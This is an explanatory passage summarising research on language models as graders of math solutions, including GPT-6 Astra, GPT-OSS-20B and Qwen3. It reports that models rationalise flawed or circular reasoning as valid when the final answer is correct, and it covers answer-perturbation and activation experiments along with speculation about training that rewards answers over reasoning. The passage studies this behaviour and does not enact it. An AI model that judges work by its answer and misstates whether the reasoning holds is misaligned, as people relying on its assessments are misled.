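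A generous teacher might also assume this. People did little better than chance at marking down solutions with a missing step. The same difficulty arises with a circular solution in which the student asserts that a collection of 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, must contain 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with reasoning that the trucks plus twice the trucks make 60. An LLM judge labelled this forced rationalization because the student never wrote that equation. But the solution does contain the idea in words, among many invented principles, so the model's reading is arguably fair. The judge and a human agreed on how the grader had handled the flaw in 75 of the 100 traces checked.

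The evidence that the right answer causes these failures is stronger. The researchers added 1 to the final answer in solutions that had fooled four openly available models and left the reasoning unchanged. The models changed their verdict in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. Replacing the models' internal activity with the activity a wrong answer produces had a similar effect, and forced rationalization became much rarer.

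A classifier trained on GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity also estimated the chance that the model represented a flawed solution's reasoning as valid. In a trace where the model went on to accept the solution, the estimate rose from about 50% at the start to above 80% just before the verdict.

Something similar could happen with conflicting documents. A model that has settled on Ashby Water as Petrie's employer might accept any story that supports that answer, including one in which the college lends Petrie to the company. This is still a conjecture, because Sun and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a model can work out the right answer for itself, which it can't do for Petrie's employer.

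Even if the gap between solving and grading does lead to over-rationalization, that wouldn't mean more capable models do it more. The gap was about 70 points for o1 and little more than 10 for Claude Fable 5. Model size alone had no consistent effect on how much the final answer influenced the verdict. Changing the answer flipped the verdict in 80.5% of cases for the smallest Qwen3 model, 50.5% for a middle-sized one and 87.3% for the largest. Sun and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the cause is training that rewards correct answers regardless of the reasoning, and that some developers may already have found ways to improve checking.

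These graders include the most recent models in any of this evidence, but they weren't reconciling sources. There appears to be no published count of over-rationalization in a model released in 2026. Huo and colleagues' claim is based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two 2024 models that OpenAI has since superseded several times.
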